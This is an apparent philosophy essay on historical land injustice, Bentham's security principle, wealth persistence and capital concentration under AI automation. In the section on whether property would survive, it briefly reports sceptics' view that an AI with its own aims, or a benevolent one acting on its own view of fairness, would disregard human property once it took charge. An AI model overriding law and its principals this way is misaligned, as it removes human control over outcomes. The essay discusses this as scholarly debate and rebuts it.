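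Waldron has suggested that circumstances can supersede claims to sovereignty too, because people now expect a state to perform many functions that earlier governments did not. But those expectations formed under institutions that indigenous people had little part in designing. Waldron also grants that a state's continuing wrongs against them bear on whether their claims have been superseded. His thesis could still hold in principle, but a government that is still breaking its treaties could not rely on it.

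### What survives when the land stays

Harrison distinguishes two remedies that people often confuse. Restitution returns the very thing that someone took. Reparation makes up for the injury that a wrongful act caused, and must come from the wrongdoer. It can include money, an apology or political reform. Harrison argues that changed circumstances may rule out restitution but almost never reparation, since F can apologise even in the worst drought.

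F can probably do more than apologise. If it invaded five years before the drought, it took 109,500 barrels it had no right to. During the drought, its 50 people receive 60 barrels a day and need 50, so they could repay 10 a day and clear the debt in 30 years. For New Zealand, Harrison suggests reserving government posts for people of Māori descent, funding assistance through taxes on everyone else, or helping Māori groups buy land within their original holdings as it comes up for sale. None of these measures would force anyone out of their home.

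Harrison accuses Waldron of running the two remedies together. The criticism is fair to the 1992 article, which uses the word "reparation" almost throughout, but less fair to the 2004 one, where Waldron says that compensation for the original wrong is a separate question. He has since agreed, in a reply to critics, that supersession does not cancel such compensation, and that an unpaid debt can grow as if it earned interest. So on Waldron's account, people may be entitled to stay on land and still owe something for how they came to have it.

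This debt also weakens the incentive to take and wait. If the settlers in the earlier example had to pay £500,000 whenever they kept the district for good, the seizure would be worth £290,000 on average, slightly less than it cost. The deterrent works only if the first settlers care about what their grandchildren will have to pay.

It is harder to say who owes the debt and who can collect it. By Harrison's definition, only a wrongdoer owes reparation and only the person he injured can claim it, but in the second valley both are dead. The government that the conquerors set up still exists, so the tenants could claim against it. But if it paid them from an equal tax on every family, they would fund 90% of their own compensation.

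Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, finds a further weakness in any theory that requires a present injury, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Without the seizure, different people would have met and married, and today's tenants would probably never have been born, so it is hard to say that the seizure made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Lambrecht proposes to base redress on the wrong itself, which removes the need to compare the tenants' lives with lives they could not have had. A man who slips into a stranger's house and sleeps in the bed wrongs the owner, even if he leaves no trace and the owner never finds out. The proposal still needs an explanation of how a wrong to their grandparents gives living people a claim. One answer is that each generation that refuses to pay commits a new wrong against the victims' descendants alive at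 the time.

### When nearly every title is tainted

Suppose that in a third valley, records show that the owners' grandparents stole five of the 100 farms and bought the other 95. A court could return the five farms or make their owners pay compensation. The other owners could check the register and see that they were safe, so there would be little alarm, and Bentham's complaint about bombarding a city to catch a few thieves would not apply.

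Real histories are often much worse. The British acquired more than half of New Zealand's land from the Ngāi Tahu. Truccone describes the Conquest of the Desert, a series of military campaigns in the late 19th century through which Argentina gained about 50 million hectares, nearly a fifth of its present mainland. Soldiers killed many of the indigenous inhabitants and forced others onto poor land.

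Small wrongs also accumulate. If each transfer of a farm carries a 2% chance of force or fraud, about a third of farms will have a wrong somewhere in their history after 20 transfers, and nearly two-thirds after 50. If all the land was first taken in a single conquest, every farm has a wrong in its history from the start.

The security argument applies here too, because almost no owner could be sure of keeping anything if a title were defeated by a wrong anywhere in its history. The victims' titles may fail as well, since the farmers whom the conquerors expelled may have descended from earlier conquerors. Waldron observes that everyone descends from settlers and calls claims based on prehistoric first occupancy absurd.

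A rectifier can partly answer this by comparing claims. The tenants need to show only that their family's title was better than that of the people who drove them out, not that it was perfect all the way back. This works well for a recent, well-documented seizure, but less well where several peoples have taken the same land from one another.

In practice, governments have limited which past takings they reopen. Baade's *Post-Conflict Land Restitution* compares the return of land in Germany, after the Second World War and after the Cold War, with a 2011 Colombian law. Both countries excluded some groups of victims, and their constitutional courts accepted this. After reunification, Germany did not return land that had changed hands under Soviet occupation between 1945 and 1949, and Colombia's law covers only land that people lost from 1991 onwards. Such limits reassure most owners, but a family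 that lost its farm shortly before the cutoff has no weaker a moral claim than one that lost its farm shortly after.

Where most titles are tainted, reopening them one at a time may be the worst method. Suppose a country has a million doubtful titles and its courts can settle 2,000 a year. Settling them all would take 500 years, and owners might struggle to borrow against their land or sell it while they waited. An annual levy of 1% on the value of all land would apply to every owner at once, and each would know roughly what he had to pay. The money could go to identifiable descendants of the victims, and otherwise to the poorest people, as Nozick's rule of thumb suggests. Bentham's warning about alarm is a much weaker objection to a regular levy than to reopening a million titles.

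The levy would charge some owners with clean titles and pay some people whose ancestors suffered no wrong, which a strict rectifier would object to. Exempting those owners would require the inquiry into history that the levy was meant to avoid. If nobody fixes the total in advance, owners will not know when they have paid what they owe, and may reasonably fear that the rate will keep rising.

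## Whether protected holdings stay in the same hands

Bentham believed that large holdings would break up on their own, and that a government could therefore protect every owner while the country still became more equal. If he was right, nobody would need a permanent levy on land, and the complaint that the security principle makes the existing distribution permanent fails.

### Bentham's forecast

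Bentham calls time "the only mediator" between security and equality. When an owner dies, his property passes to people who have not yet formed expectations about it, so the law can spread it more widely without disappointing anyone. Bentham suggests limiting what people may do by will, to keep too much from collecting in one person's hands. If someone leaves no will, spouse or direct relations, he would have the law choose the heirs so as to promote equality.

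He also expects commerce to shrink large properties little by little, as long as the law does not maintain monopolies, restrain trade or permit entails, which keep an estate undivided in one family. In his account, rich heirs are vain and spend without producing, while poor people are used to hardship and go on working and saving. He thought this was already happening in Europe, where a few great proprietors had once owned everything.

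The argument about death is weaker than it looks, because the children of rich people usually expect to inherit. A man of 30 who has always known that he will inherit the farm has planned around it much as his father did. Distant cousins may have no such plans, but they seldom inherit large estates.

Dividing estates among children may not spread ownership either. Suppose every couple in the first valley has four children, who inherit equally and marry people of their own class. The 100 owning couples have 400 children, who form 200 couples. Each child inherits a quarter of a farm, so each couple has half a farm. But the 900 tenant couples have likewise become 1,800, so the owners are still a tenth of the families and still own all the land. Inheritance spreads the land only if the owners have more children than the tenants or marry outside their class.

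### Six centuries in Florence

In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) study how long family advantages last by matching surnames in Florence's 1427 tax records with those of people who paid tax there in 2011. The 1427 records list each household's occupations and property. Barone and Mocetti had no family trees, so they count people as descendants if they have the same surname in the same city. This is a better guess in Italy than it would be in most countries, because Italian surnames are varied and local.

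They first estimated what people with each surname earned in 1427, and then tested whether this predicted what people with that surname earn now. It did, with an elasticity of about 0.04, which means that if one family's ancestors earned twice as much as another's, its members earn about 3% more today. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more than descendants of one at the 10th. For wealth in land and buildings, the gap is 12%.

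Defenders and critics of Bentham can both use these figures. An elasticity of 0.04 and a gap of 5% today imply that the ancestors' earnings differed by a factor of three or four, so nearly all of that advantage has gone. But for 4% of it to survive 20 generations, each generation must have passed on about 85% of its relative advantage on average (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04). If each had passed on only half, less than a millionth would have survived. At the 85% rate, a tenant's disadvantage may last beyond his great-grandchildren's lifetimes.

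The rate has probably varied over time. Barone and Mocetti find that mobility was much lower in the 15th century than it is now, so the early generations may have passed on almost everything. They also find signs of a "glass floor" under the upper class, whose descendants seem less likely to fall far. People whose namesakes were lawyers, bankers, goldsmiths, doctors or pharmacists in 1427 are more likely to work in the same occupation today.

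The matching is imperfect because two unrelated families can share a name. This should make persistence look weaker than it was, and the estimate does rise slightly when rare surnames get more weight. By reassigning surnames at random, Barone and Mocetti also confirmed that the connection depends on the real names. A greater difficulty for Bentham is that Florence went through six centuries of political upheaval. He had predicted that old fortunes would shrink while the law protected them, but some of those in Florence may have shrunk because of war or confiscation.

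### The sons of slaveholders

Slaveholders in the American South, by contrast, lost a large holding all at once. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) compared white Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. By 1870, those that had owned more slaves had lost substantially more wealth. Their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. In an earlier version of the paper, Ager and colleagues reported that the slaveholders' grandsons had overtaken the others in education and occupation.

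Connections probably explain more of this than business skill does. The sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, much as the owners' children do in the valley example. An elite can therefore survive losing much of its property, as long as its members keep their land, their education and their ties to one another.

The comparison is between white families who had been equally rich, so it does not show whether the people they had enslaved made any economic gains. It also does not show that the old slaveholders' families recovered everything they had lost, because the families they caught up with had been through the same war. Still, the finding counts against the expectation that a single act of rectification will break up a ruling class. It also counts against Bentham's warning about sudden emancipation, since the damage to the families' relative position lasted about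 a generation.

### New families at the top

The evidence from Florence and the South concerns whether the same families stay wealthy. A tenant might care more about how much the wealthiest families own, whichever families they are. If a lottery gave the valley's farms to 100 new families every year, no family would keep its land for long, but nine families in ten would still own nothing.

World figures on this second matter do not support Bentham's forecast. The richest 10% of people own 75% of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. The richest 0.001% are fewer than 60,000 people, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. Their share of world wealth has risen from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6% today. Since the 1990s, multimillionaires' wealth has grown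 by about 8% a year, almost twice as fast as that of the poorest half.

Some of the people at the top in 1995 are no longer there, so these figures provide little evidence about particular families. Bentham could also answer that his forecast assumed free trade and no monopolies, and that no country has fully met those conditions. But he offered the forecast as a reason for the poor to accept the protection of existing property, and it is a weak reason if it depends on reforms that the owners may be able to block.

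### Why wages matter

Most people who start with nothing acquire property by saving part of their wages. Suppose that over a generation the existing capital in a country grows from 100 units to 150, and people save another 50 from their wages. The richest tenth began with 75% of the capital, and they contribute 15 of the 50 new units. They end up with 127.5 units out of 200, so saving from wages has reduced their share to about 64% without anybody taking anything from them.

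Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, add that accumulation has tended to correct itself. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless wars, wasteful heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As the rich build more hammers, each one earns its owner less and the workers who use them earn more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

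They expect this correction to fail under full automation, by which they mean plentiful capital and machines that can make everything people want, or a close substitute. Robots would stay useful however many there were, because they would not need people to operate them. Nearly all income would then go to the machines' owners.

The result in the simplest case is a frozen distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about a similar essay, explains why. If nobody earns wages, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, then everyone's capital grows at the same rate. Let *K* be what a person owns at the start, *r* the yearly return and *s* the fraction of it that everybody saves. After *t* years:

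capital = *K* × (1 + *sr*)ᵗ

share = *K* × (1 + *sr*)ᵗ ÷ [total *K* × (1 + *sr*)ᵗ] = *K* ÷ total *K*

The growth term cancels, so each person's share stays what it was on the first day. Someone who owns a millionth of the world's capital when wages end will always own a millionth, though the total may become enormous. A person who owns nothing will still own nothing, however fast capital grows. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans now have no wealth or have debts greater than their assets. Anyone who arrived later without an inheritance, including a digital mind, would be in the same position.

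Even this may overstate how well small owners will do, because the formula assumes that everyone owns the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots, and shares in companies will probably gain more value. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%.

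Trammell and Patel measure the likely outcome with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The American figure for income before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the coefficient to settle at a level such as 0.95 if taxes, saving and returns are equal and there are no shocks. It keeps rising if the rich save more or earn higher returns, as they have in the past. They think higher returns are likely to last because the fastest-growing firms are often private, and only large investors can buy into them.

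### A levy at death

Bentham's own remedy, intervention at death, would work well against a frozen distribution. Suppose that the richest tenth hold 75% of all capital, there are no wages, and returns and saving rates are equal. At the death of each generation, the state takes 40% of every estate and shares the proceeds equally among everyone. The top tenth's heirs keep 60% of the family capital and, being a tenth of the population, get back a tenth of the levy:

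new share = 0.6 × old share + 0.4 × 0.1

Their share falls from 75% to 49% after one generation and to 33.4% after two, and keeps falling towards 10%. The last column of the table shows what happens if their capital grows three times as much as everyone else's between levies. This is roughly the difference after 30 years if their capital grows at 8% a year and everyone else's grows at a little over 4%.

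| Generations that have died | No levy | 40% levy | 40% levy, but the top tenth's capital grows three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 49% | 58% |
| 2 | 75% | 33.4% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 75% | 18.4% | 49.0% |

With unequal growth, the levy stops concentration from getting worse but leaves the top tenth with nearly half of all holdings. Without the levy, the top tenth would have 90% after one generation.

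Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances. They argue that people care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and that around half of inherited wealth is money left over because someone died sooner than planned. A tax on inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living would. This is close to Bentham's reason for waiting until the owner dies, though they are concerned with growth rather than disappointment.

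The remedy depends on owners dying, so if medicine or computing allowed them to live indefinitely, the levy would never fall due and the top tenth would keep their 75%. Trusts could have the same effect sooner. A rich family can already put its fortune into a trust that supports its descendants without letting them spend the capital quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to spread. Bentham relied on heirs wasting their inheritance, which these trusts would prevent. They would also in effect bring back the entail, which most Western countries abolished one or two centuries ago.

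A government could replace the levy at death with an annual levy of about 1.7%, which would take the same 40% over 30 years. Bentham accepted regular and foreseeable taxes, so he might not have objected. But he could no longer say that the levy falls on people who had formed no expectations, since a living owner would pay it every year and know what it cost her.

### Who would own the galaxies

In 2026, whether today's wealth should last for ever became part of an argument about space. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what they think governments should do about AI. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040. By then AI does most white-collar work, and everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" that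 rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The scenario also includes auctions of galaxies, but the team put these in an epilogue and a supplement on space, rather than the main text, for fear of putting off readers in Washington.

The epilogue distributes claims on space widely and lets people sell them. Rich people can therefore use their assets on Earth to buy other people's galaxies, so earlier wealth shapes who owns the universe. Critics object that this creates a permanent underclass, even if its members are rich by the standards of 2026.

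Free and fair sales could undo an equal distribution of claims on space. Suppose that on the day of the sale, all claims on space and all assets on Earth are worth 100 units each. The richest tenth of people have 75 units of Earth assets and, from the equal distribution, 10 units of space. If they trade all their Earth assets for claims at the market price, they will own 85 units of space, and everyone else will own the other 15 and all the assets on Earth. The trade itself doesn't change anyone's total wealth. But if space later becomes millions of times more valuable than the Earth, the richest tenth will own about 85% of everything.

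Sellers could easily make this mistake. After the fall of the Soviet Union, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. But a seller may prefer a comfortable life now to a galaxy that nobody will reach for millions of years, and it is not clear that anyone should stop him.

A critic who wants to prevent this can propose making the shares inalienable, so that nobody may sell, mortgage or lease them. People already accept such limits on selling organs or pension rights. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach and 8 billion people, each person would keep two and a half galaxies. The rule would block some trades that both sides want, and it would freeze a distribution more completely than Bentham ever proposed. Its supporters think equal shares are fair enough to freeze, so they disagree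 with the epilogue at least partly about the baseline, not just about permanence.

Allocating space in stages would deal with permanence more directly. People might divide up everything within 1,000 light-years now and allocate each more distant shell later, under rules not yet written. If stars were evenly spread, the first allocation would cover an eighth of the stars within 2,000 light-years and a thousandth of those within 10,000. A mistake in the early rounds would affect a small part of the total, and people born in the meantime could help decide the later ones. The supplement discusses a similar scheme, in which a tenth of the resources would be allocated immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. But people might make copies of themselves to claim more shares, unless the rules counted all the copies as one person.

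Critics of the epilogue argue that the distribution of property would matter even if the poorest person alive had a galaxy, because a mind needs energy to keep running. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They concede that their argument from human rights seems to lose its force once people's basic needs are met. Their other arguments, such as the one from the luck of where a person is born, have no obvious limit of this kind, so they may be better suited to an underclass of galaxy owners.

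Enforcement would also be far stricter than in any earlier society. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing resources belonging to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea, mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes, and acknowledges that nightwatchmen would lock in whatever code they enforced. Florence's old families lost most of their advantage over six centuries that included wars and changes of government. A perfectly reliable nightwatchman would prevent holdings from dispersing in that way.

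### Whether property would survive at all

Every forecast of this kind assumes that AI systems would continue to respect human property. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists this among several unstated assumptions that their argument needs. Others are that humans remain the main holders of capital, and that they can still make sensible investment decisions when other minds have far surpassed theirs.

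Sceptics point out that property depends on somebody's power to enforce it. The Aztecs, for example, lost their gold to the better-armed Spanish. An AI with aims of its own would have little reason to honour entries in a government database. The sceptics add that an AI that cared about humanity would have little reason to either, because the distribution of property on the day it took charge would be largely a matter of luck. On this view, people who buy shares in AI companies in the hope of owning a galaxy are wrong to expect either kind of AI to respect their claims.

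The second half of this argument repeats the egalitarian objection, with an AI as the judge. It assumes that a benevolent AI would act on its own view of fair shares. But companies currently train their systems to serve users and obey the law, and a system that did this faithfully would protect existing property unless the law changed. The people who decide what the law is and what the AI is for also tend to be rich. An AI could uphold existing property very efficiently, and Bentham's critics have more to fear from that than from an AI that ignores property or redistributes it.

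### Trade and votes

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* gives the most confident defence of Bentham's optimism. It responds to worries like the one in MacAskill's *How to make the future better* (2025), that a country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority by seizing the resources of the solar system. Marx, they reply, made the same mistake about industry. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets move resources to whoever can use them best, and that democracies can tax the winners or break up their companies.

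Goldstein and Salib's argument about trade proves less than they suggest, because trade transfers assets more readily than it transfers wealth. Suppose a woman seizes an asteroid worth £10 million to her and £15 million to a mining company with better drills. The company buys it for £12 million. The asteroid has gone to its best user, as they predict, and she is £2 million better off than if she had kept it. Similarly, a founder's heirs can stay rich after the firm loses its dominance if they sold their shares in time.

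Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining so easy that people will trade their way out of any inefficient arrangement. They quote the view that the remaining question will then be largely "who starts with what", which is also the question behind the objection. They also expect very long lives to improve markets, because people who will live for millennia have reason to care about the distant future. But such long lives would also end inheritance, which Bentham thought was the only occasion for painless redistribution.

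Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that wages could survive even if AI systems are better than people at every task. The AIs may be too busy with the most valuable work to do the rest, and employers would then hire people for it. Some customers may also prefer human labour and pay more for it as they grow richer. If wages survive, people can keep saving from them, and the constant-share formula does not apply. They accept that the argument could fail if valuable work for the AIs ran short, or if the AIs competed with people for things people need to live.

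The answer therefore depends mostly on taxation. Goldstein and Salib expect that voters who can't earn a living will vote for redistribution, and that a government which needs their votes will provide it. They reject the comparison with Gulf oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because the state owns the oil and needs few people to extract it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to keep production going and pay their taxes.

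This reassures an ordinary citizen only if she is one of the owners. If the top tenth own most of the AI, the government depends mainly on them. Goldstein and Salib reply that in a democracy a narrow group of owners is easy to outvote, and that if one private company owned all the AI labour, the majority could expropriate it. That may be true, but expropriation would spread the alarm that Bentham warned against.

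The votes might also no longer count. Goldstein and Salib borrow a theory that democracy began as a way for the rich to make a believable promise to share with the poor, who could otherwise revolt. A government with a robot army might not fear a revolt. Goldstein and Salib suggest that new weapons could give rulers more to fear from ordinary people, and Trammell and Patel suggest something similar. But a weapon such as an engineered virus kills people and leaves machines running, so it would be a poor threat against a state run mostly by machines.

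Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that essentially every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and that these payments could continue. For those who want a firmer guarantee, they compare schemes by how much control each gives citizens over capital. A basic income gives hardly any. A state investment fund gives somewhat more, because the state can vote as a shareholder. Giving each citizen her own shares gives more still, and she would keep receiving dividends even if the company moved abroad. The scheme that gives the most control would let citizens hold switches that shut down particular machines, as a replacement for the power to strike.

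Companies' ability to move abroad may be the biggest obstacle to the taxes that Goldstein and Salib rely on. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are and puts all her new investment in the other country. At a return of 5% a year, she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100% a year, which they think full automation might allow, this takes a year or less. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so she could build them almost anywhere, including at sea or in space. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a tax covering the whole world would be likely to work, and they see only a tenuous hope that governments will agree on one.

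## How much protection a doubtful holding keeps

Even if governments agreed on a tax that no investor could escape, they would still have to decide how much they may fairly take. A strict rectifier would take back every stolen holding in full, while Bentham would generally leave the existing distribution alone. There is a position between these two. An innocent owner of stolen land suffers when she loses it, which is a reason against taking it, but the reason is much stronger for some owners than for others.

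Bentham's disappointment-prevention principle is a presumption in the owner's favour, which good enough evidence can overturn. In *Pannomial Fragments*, his notes towards a complete code of laws, he tells the legislator to give a disputed thing to whoever would be most disappointed at not having it, unless some other arrangement would produce more happiness. Anyone who claims this exception must prove it.

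### Three owners with the same bad title

Suppose three owners in the second valley all trace their titles to the original seizure. A farmer works ten hectares herself and lives in the house where she was born. A landlord lives in the capital and collects rent on 500 hectares. A land company bought another 500 hectares last year at 60% of the usual price, because its lawyers had warned that the tenants might reclaim the land.

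The American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin offers one way to tell these owners apart. In *Property and Personhood* (1982), she distinguishes personal property, which is bound up with its holder's sense of who she is, from fungible property, which the holder could swap for anything of equal market value. Her test is whether a replacement would relieve the pain of losing the thing. If a thief steals a wedding ring from a jeweller, insurance money makes up for the loss, but no sum may be enough for someone who wore the ring out of love. By this test, the farmer's house is personal property. The company's land is fungible, and so is most of the landlord's, since another investment with the same income would serve him as well.

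Bentham had already drawn a similar distinction in *Pannomial Fragments*, between what a thing would fetch in exchange and the special value it has for one person, such as the value of affection. But he counts every pain of disappointment, while Radin protects expectations only when the thing is part of a person's plans for her own future and the attachment is healthy. Radin gives no special protection to a "caricature capitalist" who cannot express her nature without controlling a vast quantity of things and other people.

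Radin relies on moral consensus to say which attachments are healthy, and Schnably, in *Property and Pragmatism*, denies that this consensus exists. He has a point about hard cases, since people would disagree about a landlord who lived on his 500 hectares and had planted every wood on them. But they would disagree much less about the difference between a home and property held for rent, and most cases require only that distinction.

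Like Waldron's appeal to daily use, Radin's test can favour a tenant, because fields that are fungible to the landlord may be central to the life of someone who has ploughed them for 30 years.

What the owners knew also matters, but it doesn't by itself distinguish the farmer from the company, because everyone in the valley knows about the seizure. The company could have bought land elsewhere, while the farmer had built her life on hers before she was old enough to ask where it came from. The company also got a 40% discount because of the risk. That was a fair bet if it had a 40% chance of losing the land, so it can hardly ask the tenants to bear the loss now.

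An owner who expects to lose the land may be less disappointed when it happens, and Bentham's theory can take that into account. But someone like Quigley's car thief may feel sure of keeping what he stole, and he would then be as disappointed as anyone to lose it. To discount his disappointment, a legislator needs one of the tests of legitimacy that egalitarians have debated. The political theorist Robert Goodin does discount it in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, although he writes as a utilitarian. He holds that thieves cannot reasonably expect to keep their booty, nor monopolists their profits, however likely they are to succeed.

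### The size of the holding

The landlord has 50 times as much land as the farmer. This counts against him if, as Bentham accepted, an extra pound does less for a rich man than for a poor one. Bentham imagined a prince as rich as 1,000 labourers put together, and thought it would be a lot if the prince were even five or ten times as happy as one of them.

A common way to make this idea exact is to measure happiness by the natural logarithm of wealth. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of happiness, ln 2. Suppose a government takes £5 million from a woman who has £10 million, and divides it equally among 500 people who have £10,000 each. Her wealth halves, so she loses ln 2. Each recipient's wealth doubles, so together they gain 500 × ln 2. The transfer would do more harm than good only if disappointment made her loss more than 500 times as bad as the loss of the money alone.

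Bentham's claim that losing a quarter of one's fortune outweighs doubling it hints at how large he thought this multiplier was. On the logarithmic scale, losing a quarter subtracts 0.29 and doubling adds 0.69, so the claim holds only if losses weigh at least 2.4 times as much as gains. Even if disappointment were a further effect that tripled this figure, the multiplier would be about 7.

A multiplier of 7 is enough to protect small owners. If a government takes half of someone's wealth to double what people with £10,000 have, it can help one person for every £20,000 the owner has. With an owner who has £100,000, that is five people, and the owner's disappointment outweighs their gain. The two are equal at £140,000, when seven people gain. Above that level, disappointment alone can't justify leaving the money with the owner.

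The full calculation has other terms. A transfer does more harm than good when

*mL* + *A* + *P* > *G*

where *L* is the happiness the owner loses from having less money, *m* is the multiplier for disappointment, *A* is the alarm among other owners, *P* is the harm done when people work and save less, and *G* is what the recipients gain. In the example, *L* is ln 2 and *G* is 500 × ln 2. With *m* at 7, alarm and lost production would have to add up to about 342 units to forbid the transfer.

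That is less than it sounds, because alarm can spread to many people. If a million other owners hear of the transfer, each needs to suffer only 0.00034 units, the same as someone with £10,000 would suffer from losing £3.40. For large fortunes, therefore, nearly all the protection comes from alarm and lost production and hardly any from the owner's disappointment, so a landlord's ruined plans are the weakest part of his argument.

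The alarm that other owners feel when the rich lose property is a weaker reason against a general rule than against a single seizure. Suppose the government halves 1,000 fortunes of £10 million instead of one. The recipients' gain is 1,000 times as large, so to outweigh it, each of the million other owners would have to suffer as much as if they had lost 29% of their wealth. The larger programme might well frighten people more, but it would have to frighten them about 1,000 times as much. If the law also sets a clear threshold, most owners can see that they are below it. Their remaining fear is that a later legislature will lower it, and how reasonable that fear is depends on the country's politics.

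Bentham concedes in *Pannomial Fragments* that if only the immediate effects counted, a legislator designing a new constitution should take from the richest until fortunes were equal or nearly so. He thinks alarm and the loss of any reason to work reverse this conclusion, and that levelling would destroy happiness and then life itself. But he is describing levelling carried as far as it can go, so his warning has little bearing on a rule that halves the largest fortunes and leaves everyone else's alone.

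He also defends large fortunes as a reserve that helps a country feed its people, and says England could hold off famine longer than British India could. This is a reason to let large fortunes exist, but they help in a famine only if somebody can draw on them.

Logarithms are only an approximation, and much of a £10 million fortune may be a working business that would lose value if broken up. That loss could be large and belongs in *P*. The calculation also has no term for how the owner came by the money, so it weakens an honest founder's claim as much as that of a conqueror's heir. It answers the complaint that the security principle protects every distribution equally, but answering the complaint about origins still requires the other factors.

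### Conserving what exists

In this arithmetic, £5 million of anything is interchangeable with £5 million of anything else. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) rejected this way of thinking, arguing that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's principle to argue that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He gives the example of Job in the Bible, whose children die when God lets Satan test him. God later gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first family. Nebel extends the point to artworks, cultures and institutions such as the University of Oxford. He adds that the reason to preserve them is not absolute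 and that conservatives may disagree about how strong it is.

A defender of present holdings might hope to use this argument because it would give existing ownership some weight of its own. That weight would not depend on alarm, and no calculation about wealth would cancel it.

Whether the argument applies depends on what would disappear. If the landlord's 500 hectares pass to his tenants, the fields, woods and barns remain, and only the names on the register change. One of Nebel's cases seems closer to this than Job's does. In it, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any confusion or other downside. Many people would say that being the present custom doesn't make driving on the left any better. A particular distribution of land likewise seems to have no value for its own sake, and it may be bad if it came from conquest. Nebel accepts that in cases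 of injustice the status quo can preserve bad things instead of good ones.

Nebel also discusses a test by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord for detecting irrational attachment to the status quo. Under this test, someone who opposes a change in either direction should explain why the present level is best. An owner who thinks wealth should become neither more nor less equal would need to give such an explanation. He can reply that any change would do harm and cause alarm. That is a good reply if true, but it is Bentham's argument and doesn't depend on Cohen's.

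An estate may include a great house with its paintings, a school that the family pays for, and customs that would not survive division into 50 farms. Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep such things together. But a law could require any new owner to do that, so the principle protects the collection but not the family's title to it.

The principle favours a particular holder only where part of the value lies in who holds the thing. The farmer's house may be an example, if a family's long life in one place is worth preserving, and the homeland of an indigenous people may be another. But like Moore's right to stay, this reason would equally have protected the farmers who were driven out, and it does not support the company.

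### Less than keeping the thing

An owner's expectation may justify some protection even if it does not justify keeping the land. Goodin bases this view on how compensation works in practice. Courts awarding damages rarely ask whether the victim acquired their wealth justly. John D. Rockefeller may have built Standard Oil by dubious means, but a vandal who sprays paint on its petrol pumps still has to pay for the cleaning. Goodin concludes that compensation is meant to let people carry on with plans they reasonably made, and has little to do with whether the earlier distribution was right.

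If that is the purpose, redistribution need not conflict with it. Like Bentham, Goodin accepts taxes that people can foresee, such as a long-standing progressive income tax. On his account, expectations give people a claim against sudden and unpredictable changes, and a government can reduce inequality a great deal without such changes.

Keeping the thing itself matters most when money can't replace it. Goodin distinguishes giving people another means to the same end, such as a similar car, from paying them to pursue some different end. In a survey for a commission on a third London airport, 8% of residents said that no price would compensate them for moving away. Goodin allows that the government might still be right to build the airport, but it could not claim that its payments left those residents with no complaint. The farmer could likewise say that no price would compensate her for losing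 her house, so there is a strong case for letting her stay and compensating the tenants in some other way.

Compensation suits cases where the state needs one particular thing, such as a field in the path of a railway. It works poorly when the aim is to reduce a large holding, because full payment leaves the owner as rich as before, as with Mill's landlords. Owners whom the state misled may be an exception. Brown (2011), in *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations*, argues that fairness to individuals is a firmer basis for paying such owners than total happiness is.

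Notice costs the state less than compensation. Goodin cites the reformers who abolished well-paid but idle posts in the British civil service only when the holders died. He also argues that when someone loses his earnings for good, welfare benefits should at first replace most of his old income, because he can't drop his commitments at once, and then fall as he adjusts. The landlord could likewise receive a falling share of his rents for some years while he pays off his debts and finds other work.

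But delay comes at the tenants' expense, and it can spare the owner most of the loss. At an interest rate of 5%, losing £5 million 25 years from now is equivalent to losing about £1.5 million today.

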